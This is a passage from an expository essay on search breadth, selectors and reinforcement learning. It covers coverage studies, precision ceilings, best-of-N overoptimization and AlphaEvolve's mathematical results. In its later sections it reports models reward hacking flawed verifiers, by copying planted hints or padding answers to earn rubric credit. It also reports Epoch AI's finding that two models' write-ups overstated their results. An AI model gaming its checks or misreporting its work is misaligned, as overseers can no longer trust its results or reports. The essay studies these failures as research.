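A base model might have reached some correct answers by luck, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger model, consistently raised coverage. On their account, new solutions have to come from outside the model.

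Several later comparisons agree, although each is limited. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of what changes inside the model, examines 29 problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but they were a weak test of its limits because they were school-level problems that it already solved in 23.5% of single attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems with 64 samples and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard training lost 6.3% of problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not.

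Small gains and losses like these can occur without any change in the model. Suppose p is 0.005 for some problem and each test draws 128 samples. Coverage is then about 47%, so if the same model is tested twice, about half the time it will solve the problem in only one of the tests.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, applied stricter statistics to the claim that base models overtake trained ones as the number of samples grows. Of nine publicly available trained models, only one showed both a lead at few samples and a loss at many, and only narrowly. None did after correction for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length had also distorted the results, because cut-off answers count as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 30.6% of its answers and its trained version in 12.2%. Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition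 problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 samples, while the two with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss.

Training affects individual problems very differently, which the average does not show. A base model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Yang found that training improved results on most hard problems, but that on 2–3% of the problems the base model had solved, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Those problems accounted for the whole loss at large N. A drop in p from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 92% to 2.5%, so a few such problems can offset many modest improvements.

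Training can fail to add solutions for a simple reason. A common algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of attempts at each problem and adjusts the model according to

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and so is every advantage. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the model then learns nothing from exactly the problems that lie beyond its reach.

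Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this without a teacher. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting coloured tapes, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not improve on that. They then gave partial credit for each test case passed, which helped at first, but progress soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions. After they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the model solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

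This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it could do before, but it doesn't show that p began at exactly zero. At the default setting of 768 attempts per step, the 450 steps sampled about 345,000 programs, or about 466 per training puzzle. Training was therefore a much wider search than the test used to classify the puzzles as unsolvable. Partial credit also let the search build on incomplete solutions, as in the sorting example. The skills carried over to harder puzzles and to new combinations of familiar ones, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

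Cai and colleagues sampled each problem 256 times to find the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to only about 20 problems near that edge, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, coverage with 256 samples was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas came partly from the teacher, as Yue and colleagues would expect. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested models on problems that their base models had missed in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning brought only modest gains on these problems, and models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions did much better.

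There is also a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning cannot produce any output to which the base model gives zero probability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) discusses this argument alongside the results of ProRL, an unusually long training run that expanded what a model could solve on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others. The two are compatible because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any text. The argument therefore rules out very few outputs, and long training can make a very rare solution common.

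Qu argues that the question has no general answer because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model already produces some complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can carry out every step but never puts the steps together, training may or may not succeed. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a little practice on worked examples that combined the steps, they succeeded occasionally, and training then led to large gains.

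This fits the evidence better than either of the original positions. In the clearest cases of expansion, a feasible number of samples produced the solutions only when the researchers also gave credit for partial progress or supplied a few examples.

### Two searches from 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The search took at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

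The origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force.

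OpenAI says the agents found both the method and the proof, which would make this the most impressive result of wide search so far. Buckmaster says people chose the direction and the agents did the enormous work of turning it into a proof. The proof is equally valid either way, but only OpenAI's account would show a search arriving at the central idea by itself. No one has reported what 100 agents would have achieved in the same time, so we can't tell how much the result depended on the number of agents.

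A month later, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) described a failure. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

The two searches differed in more than size. An agent working on a proof can have a computer check each step, and a correct step stays correct. An agent inventing a training method has to run compute-intensive experiments and interpret noisy results, so it can try fewer ideas and may keep the wrong ones. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that even if more samples had produced the idea, the agent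 would still have had difficulty making it work.

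## Does a better selector prevent unintended solutions?

A wider search produces more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that look correct. The system returns only one candidate, so its success depends on how well the selector tells them apart. A better selector lets fewer unintended solutions through. The accuracy it needs depends mainly on how rare correct solutions are.

### The precision ceiling

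Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that draws N candidates and returns one at random from those the selector accepts. If the selector accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. As in the coverage formula, p is the probability that a candidate is correct. τ is the share of correct candidates the selector accepts, and f, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong candidates it accepts.

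The probability that a candidate is correct and passes the selector is a = τp. The probability that a candidate passes at all, correct or not, is

s = a + f(1 − p).

By the same reasoning as for coverage, at least one of N candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. A candidate that has passed is correct with probability a/s. Therefore

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and success rises toward a/s. This is the precision ceiling, and more sampling cannot raise success above it.

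Suppose again that one sorting function in a thousand is correct, so p = 0.001, and that the selector accepts every correct one, so τ = 1.

| False-positive rate f | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 |

If 1,000 of a million candidate functions are correct, a selector that accepts all of them and rejects 99.9% of the wrong ones will also accept 999 wrong functions, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. A selector for rare solutions therefore needs a false-positive rate well below the probability that a candidate is correct. Tests that work well for common solutions may be nearly useless for the improbable ones that a wide search is meant to find.

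A small trial can hide the problem. With f = 0.001 and a hundred samples, success is 9.1% and coverage is 9.5%, so the selector looks almost perfect. With a thousand samples, success is 43% and coverage is 63%, and with five thousand, success is 50% and coverage is 99%.

Emadi reaches the same formula for a system that checks candidates one at a time and returns the first it accepts. Emadi also distinguishes returning a wrong answer from returning none. With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, about 82% of returned answers are correct, however many attempts the system is allowed. Allowing more attempts only makes it more likely to return an answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −5, each extra attempt changes the score by 0.2 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.02 on average, so it does harm even if computing is free. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl,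 Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this effect with real programming tests. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### Stricter selectors and stronger generators

Making a selector stricter usually lowers τ as well as f. The ceiling depends on the ratio f/τ, so it rises only if strictness cuts false positives by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Strictness also does more harm when there are few candidates. In Iyengar's data on software issues, an agent's single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Filtering that attempt through a language-model verifier at a fixed threshold lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes.

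Spending on a better selector can still improve results more than spending on more candidates. In an invented example of Emadi's, each candidate has a 0.2 chance of being correct and costs 1 unit of money to generate, with a budget of 12 units. A cheap selector costs another 0.1 per candidate and picks a correct one 65% of the time when there is one to pick. A better selector costs another 0.8 per candidate and does so 95% of the time. The budget covers ten candidates with the cheap selector and only six with the better one, but 70% of the better selector's answers are correct, compared with 58% of the cheap one's.

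The false-positive rate also depends on both the generator and the selector. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the selector and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. The stronger model can still have the higher ceiling, because it makes fewer mistakes. But a team that measures its tests' false-positive rate on one model and then upgrades the model no longer knows what share of wrong programs the tests accept.

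A team can partly correct for this by adjusting the threshold for accepting an answer, but only if the selector gives a score rather than a pass or fail. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, usually by predicting which of two answers people would prefer. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators. When the threshold for each generator was set to accept 90% of its correct answers, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce.

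### When the highest scorer is the wrong choice

Under the formula above, a larger N never reduces success. But best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one, and under that rule a larger N can reduce success.

Suppose 1% of candidate functions are correct and score 9, while 0.1% exploit a fault in the scoring and score 10. The rest are wrong and score lower. Best-of-N returns a correct function only when the batch contains at least one correct function and no exploit, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.989^N.

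| N | Chance that best-of-N returns a correct function |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 240 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

If the system instead picked at random from the functions that scored 9 or more, its success would rise steadily towards 91%. The candidates and scores are the same under both rules, but best-of-N always picks an exploit if there is one among the candidates.

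Iyengar proves that, in general, as N grows, best-of-N's success rate approaches the share of correct solutions among candidates with the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates. Both cases occur in real data. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weaker verifiers succeeded 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the same method succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

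Ordinary noise in the score is not enough to make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score equal to true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The expected true quality of a candidate then rises with its score at the rate

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If true quality and the selector's errors have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, and a larger N still helps. True quality falls as N grows only if the errors behave differently, for instance if they are unusually large among the top scorers, as they are when those are exploits.

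### How far best-of-N can go

Gao and colleagues also measured the rise and fall. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers and used these smaller models as the selectors.

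They measured how far selection had moved the answers from what the generator would normally write, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. With d as its square root, the gain in true quality over a single sample was

R = d(α − βd).

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the selector's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

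The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of log N. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at about 1,400 samples, and continuing to 60,000 loses only 7% of it. Larger selectors and those trained on more comparisons did better.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much those extra comparisons help. They trained selectors on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best N for each, up to 8,192. The peak in true quality grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and √log M rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. The exact shape is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fits almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). A straight line fits badly (0.571). Under either of the good fits, each further improvement requires multiplying the data. A model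 again supplied the true scores, so the result still needs testing with people.

Whether best-of-N is the right method at all depends on the generator. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far it falls short of an ideal way of answering:

shortfall ≲ R_max e^(−N/C) + √(Nε²).

R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε² is the average squared error of the selector's scores on the generator's answers. C is the largest factor by which the ideal method raises any answer's probability above the generator's. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second grows because the batch is also more likely to contain an answer with a badly mistaken score. If C is not too large, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well as any method could. If the ideal method relies heavily on answers that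 the generator almost never writes, C can be very large, and best-of-N may fall short for every N.

On a task where answers are either right or wrong, the ideal method returns only the generator's correct answers, so C = 1/p. N must then be several times 1/p to make the first term negligible, and at that N the second term is at least about √(ε²/p). If the selector accepts every correct answer, ε² is close to f, so the bound is small only when f is well below p. The precision ceiling gave the same condition.

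Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the generator. Using a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters to pick one of 8,192 answers gave an accuracy 5.6% lower than taking a single answer. Using a better one with 7 billion parameters gave an accuracy 13.1% higher than taking a single answer.

They also designed a more cautious method. It favours answers whose scores exceed a threshold, but limits how much selection can increase any answer's probability over the generator's. With the weak reward model it avoided the loss, and with the strong one it did about as well as best-of-N. The limit restrains selection of answers that are both rare under the generator and very highly scored. These include real discoveries as well as exploits, so a search for new ideas that used this method would miss some discoveries.

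### Judges that make the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several judges would help greatly if the judges erred independently. Suppose each of nine judges has a 0.3 chance of accepting a wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority accepts about 10% of wrong answers. If every judge instead accepts the same 30% of wrong answers, the majority still accepts 30%.

Real judges are closer to the second case on some tasks. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on answers to MATH-500 and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Compared with a single call, taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it raised the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor, from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra calls lower the precision ceiling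 whenever this happens, as it did on 61% of the problems, though overall success hardly changed.

On GPQA, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. Adding judges therefore helps when most of them can recognize most of the wrong answers, but it makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong on problems where most judges make the same mistake.

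The system can also select by majority vote, returning the answer the generator produces most often. On the MATH problems where Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage, majority voting stayed near 43%. The generator had produced correct answers, but on many problems a wrong answer was more common.

### Training on a flawed selector

In the cases so far, the generator stays fixed while the selector chooses from its output. Reinforcement learning uses the selector's evaluations to change the generator, which can make an exploit more common with every round.

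In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so a copy of the hint would pass. They first trained the model on example answers, of which 30% were correct, 30% were copied from the hint and 40% would fail the verifier's check. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdicts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of all its answers to those prompts were correct.

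Let A be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then A(1 − q). Training reinforces accepted answers whether or not they are hacks, so A rises, but correctness falls if q rises fast enough to outweigh the gain in A. Hacks can also reinforce themselves, because the more common they are among accepted answers, the more they influence the next update. In a simpler simulated task, correctness rose throughout when hacks started as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at 50%.

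Moya and colleagues also prove that nothing recorded during training can reliably reveal the problem. Their argument compares a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some of the same answers are hacks. The verifier gives identical verdicts in both, so training runs identically and leaves identical records, and no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to check some of the accepted answers in another way. When the researchers did this and used the results to push training away from hacks, correctness reached 97.2% with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited. Because they had planted the hack themselves, the experiment measures how badly training can go wrong, not how often it does.

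Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak selector with a strong one on more realistic tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A grader checked each answer against a rubric, a list of specific points that a good answer should contain. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical points and 19.8% of the scientific ones. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which wrongly credited about 5%. The standard of comparison was a panel of three leading models that were not used in training.

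At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the points for which the model had just started getting credit were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits, but both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, left a required claim unstated, or only touched on the right topic.

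The strong grader did not solve the other problem, the rubric itself, so what Krentsel and colleagues call the requirement gap remained open. When the panel judged the medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than to list all the ways it could go wrong.

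Mahmoud and colleagues found one warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They compared how likely the model was to write the same answers when it was given the rubric and when it wasn't. The difference closely tracked the panel's scores in all four main runs, and showed roughly when training with the weak grader stopped helping. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out only a guarantee for every possible pattern of errors. A sign that works in four runs may still fail in others.

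### Which errors do the most damage

The error rate alone does not predict what training will do. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared different kinds of error on a task where they could compute the true score exactly. An access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A language model had to name the features that caused each decision. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out which features mattered. The true score rewards naming those features and penalises naming others.

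The researchers then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with several faulty selectors while recording the true score. Before each run, they measured the selector's selection error, the chance that it picks the worse of two explanations. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

| Selector used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
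| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Rewards naming the relevant features, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Rewards naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

(Two figures are from two runs.)

The selector that rewarded naming enough features to settle the decision could be satisfied by naming nearly all of them. In one run, the model went from citing about five features to nearly nine. In the other, the selector's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The selector that ignored extra features also led the model to name unnecessary ones. The selector that checked only the decision failed because almost every answer passed at once, so in 137 of the 150 training steps the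 model had no difference between answers to learn from.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a selector optimistic if it overrates answers on average. In their main experiment, optimistic selectors did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking that reached the training step, though the uncertainty is large (1.7 to 7.3). Their explanation is that an optimistic selector rewards some bad behaviour that the model can move towards, while a pessimistic one mainly wastes good examples. Selectors that gave wrong scores but mostly ranked answers correctly did little harm. One of these, a language-model judge, left the model at 0.865.

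In ten further runs with other software and models, the selector that rewarded naming enough features always left the model worse than exact scoring did, and in seven of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. But the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the main experiment, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller.

### Selecting once compared with training

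Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same faulty selectors both ways. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 512 arithmetic questions 32 times each, and single answers were right 20.9% of the time. With a perfect selector, best-of-32 accuracy was 77.2%, equal to the coverage (the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 32). Hou then introduced random errors into the selector's verdicts, or replaced the selector with a check that looked only at the answer's format. The table shows how much of the gain from a perfect selector remained.

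| Fault in the selector | Gain kept by best-of-32 | Gain kept by training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Checks only the format | almost none | 30% and 16% |

Random errors in verdicts hurt selection more than training, because selection depends on a single choice while training averages over thousands of verdicts. With 10% of verdicts reversed, τ is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so precision cannot exceed 32% on a question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time. In training, if a fraction ε of verdicts is reversed, the average reward is 1 − ε for a correct answer and ε for a wrong one. As long as ε is below one half, correct answers still receive a higher average reward. The training algorithm also compares each reward with the group's average and spread, which removes most of the remaining distortion.

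These experiments are small, with at most two runs per setting and only one for the perfect selector. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Arunkumar and colleagues, who found that random errors did harm. But they applied a 15% error rate separately to each of ten features, which corrupted about 80% of explanations, so the two error rates are not comparable.

The format check is the more serious case because its errors are systematic. The trained model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time but gained little accuracy. In this experiment, training still kept more of the gain than selection did. But when the fault rewards a hack the model can easily produce, training can do far worse than selection. Moya and colleagues' model began with equal numbers of correct and copied examples, so picking at random among its accepted answers would probably have been right about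 half the time. After training, only about 2% of its accepted answers were correct.

Best-of-N can return only what its fixed generator produces, so selecting an exploit on one task doesn't make it more common on the next. Training can make a rare exploit common, or build up a long one that a single attempt would almost never contain, as happened with the NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal. But training isn't always worse. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal selector scores, the two methods gave similar true quality, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak in true quality.

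### Proof checkers and misstated theorems

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Unit tests, as Brown and colleagues point out, only try a program from the outside, so they can pass bad programs and fail good ones. Apart from bugs in the checker, a proof checker's false-positive rate for the theorem as written is zero. The precision ceiling is therefore 1 even for a proof that turns up once in a billion attempts, which partly explains why very wide searches have done so well in mathematics. Numerical checks of mathematical constructions give less protection, and AlphaEvolve found loopholes in some of these checks.

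The guarantee covers only the theorem as written, which can have the same gaps as any other list of requirements. If a programmer asks only for proof that a function's output is in ascending order, a checker will correctly accept a proof for GenProg's empty-list program. Mathematicians can make subtler mistakes of the same kind. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. And in Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean what its author intended.

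More samples and more checking don't fix a misstated theorem, because the error affects every proof of it. A wide search may even be more likely to exploit the error, since a misstated theorem is often easier to prove than the intended one. Someone who understands the problem can catch the error by reading the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can still be hard when the definitions are long or the subject is new.

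Many searches also have goals that cannot be stated as theorems. Emadi notes that a claim about the physical world may need new measurements, and argues that such a claim and a formal proof should not both be called "verified" without further explanation. For instance, a proof that a reactor design satisfies a set of equations does not show how well those equations describe the real reactor.

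## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

In 2025, the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. Georgiev and Wagner worked at DeepMind. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the four set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures, whereas collections of anecdotes leave out the ordinary runs. They also varied the number of parallel searches, the language model, the advice in the prompt and the scoring, so their results bear on all three views of where surprises come from.

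### Programs that search for an object

In most of the problems, the goal is to find a mathematical object that does as well as possible on some measure, such as the tightest packing of 11 hexagons inside a larger one. AlphaEvolve looks for such objects by evolving programs in a loop. Google's Gemini model rewrites some of the better programs, following any advice from the user. A scorer, usually code the user wrote, then runs and evaluates the new versions.

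AlphaEvolve's method of evolving programs comes from FunSearch, the DeepMind system that found the large cap sets. Suppose the task is to draw as many links as possible between 50 points without forming a triangle or a loop of four. A traditional search adds or removes one link at a time and often gets stuck at a messy network that no single change improves. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be described by a short program, while many of the messy ones probably can't. A search among programs therefore starts with a preference for regular objects, which is a form of prior knowledge.

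The drawback is that a call to a language model takes far more computation than testing one network. AlphaEvolve therefore usually evolves programs that search for the object instead of programs that print it. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and receives the score of the best object it finds. One model call can then start a search that tests millions of candidates with little computation. Early rounds tend to favour programs that explore widely, and later rounds favour programs that make fine adjustments.

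FunSearch used millions of model calls on a problem, whereas AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, used small models, and showed them only earlier solutions. AlphaEvolve rewrites files of up to hundreds of lines, uses stronger models, gives them more feedback, and can spend hours scoring one program. This comparison can't separate how much each change contributed. Counting model calls also understates the breadth of AlphaEvolve's search, because a thousand programs that each test a million objects test a billion objects in total. The sampling breadth, N, therefore depends on whether one counts programs or objects.

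### Results by count

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other 8. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

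On some problems, AlphaEvolve could at most match the best known result, because mathematicians have already proved that no better object exists. It also found no counterexample to any of the famous conjectures the team tested, as expected if the conjectures are true. The totals are weak evidence about mathematics in general, because the team mostly picked problems that a program could score.

### More threads and longer runs

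The team tested sampling breadth on a problem that can be stated in terms of probability. The task is to choose a distribution on an interval of width ½ so that the sum of two independent draws from it has a density with the lowest possible peak. A flat sum would have a peak of 1, while choosing the uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. The previous record was 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 after the team told it about a search method from the literature.

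They ran this problem with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads, averaging 10 to 100 runs per setting. With 20 threads, the search beat the old record much sooner than with 2, but it used more model calls in total. Ten times as many threads make calls about ten times as fast, so the speed-up must have been less than tenfold. A likely reason is that programs written at the same time cannot build on one another, as programs written in sequence can.

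The thread test measures how quickly a search reaches a result that narrower searches also reach. Two other problems are better evidence that a larger search finds something new. One scores how close the sum in the previous example can come to a flat distribution, with 1 as the upper limit. The published record was 0.8892, and a quick AlphaEvolve run reached 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 using gradients, so the team ran AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours it had also started using gradients, and it eventually reached 0.961.

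The other problem is to place as many points as possible in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid with no five on a common sphere or plane. AlphaEvolve placed 28, one more than an earlier AI-assisted search on faster hardware. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the gain to the thousands of exotic search methods that AlphaEvolve tried before one happened to work. This fits Campbell's account of variation and selection, although a language model with extensive knowledge of search methods wrote all the variants.

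### Cheap and expensive models

Changing the language model changes the knowledge in the generator. On the problem about adding two random numbers, the team compared a strong model with a cheaper one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, it reached the same result for between a fifteenth and a seventh of the price. It beat the published record for a few dollars. It lost this advantage on a harder problem, described below, where it never found the most elaborate constructions.

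Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. The team suggests that a weaker model produces worse ideas on average, but also different ones. In an evolutionary loop, a bad idea wastes little more than a model call and the time to score it, while an unusual idea that works can start a new line of descendants. This counts in favor of Campbell's view, but the team gives no figures for the mixed runs.

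### Telling the system that a better answer exists

One test of prior knowledge changed only the prompt. It used Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite version of the plane. The plane's coordinates come from a number system with q elements, where q is the square of a prime p, so the plane has q² points. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

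Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. For q = 10,201 (101²), the plane has about 104 million points. The known construction leaves out about 1.03 million of them, while q log q is about 94,000 (ignoring constant factors).

The team then repeated the experiment, this time telling AlphaEvolve in the prompt that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible, where the last term is a smaller correction. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several different constructions that matched the known size.

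Although the hint did not describe a construction, its formula might have suggested building the set from the smaller number system with p elements, since q^(3/2) equals p³. It might also have led the model to recall a published construction from its training data. Either way, the model could already write these programs but was very unlikely to do so without the hint, much as GPT-5.1 could name far more battlefields than it usually did. In Kronfeldner's terms, the hint strengthened the coupling between what the model proposed and what the scorer rewarded. On an open problem, a researcher would have to guess at a target because nobody knows which size is attainable.

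More explicit advice also helped. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and its score is the square of its size divided by n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} produces every difference from 1 to 6 and scores 16/6, or about 2.67. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 unaided, but it lowered the score to 2.6390 after the team showed it code for a classical family of such sets.

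For another problem, AlphaEvolve had to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of every d-th term stays between −2 and 2. It reached a length of about 200 on its own. When advised to try roughly multiplicative sequences, where the term at position m × n is the product of the terms at positions m and n, it reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

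Advice can also limit a search. On one classical inequality, the team hinted at a known construction, and AlphaEvolve improved its result from 1.5 to about 1.533 by trying variations on the hint, still short of the true optimum of about 1.5675. Georgiev and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve makes the most of the advice but keeps its gist. They also found that it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, so some of the knowledge behind its discoveries came from the users.

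### Loopholes in the scoring

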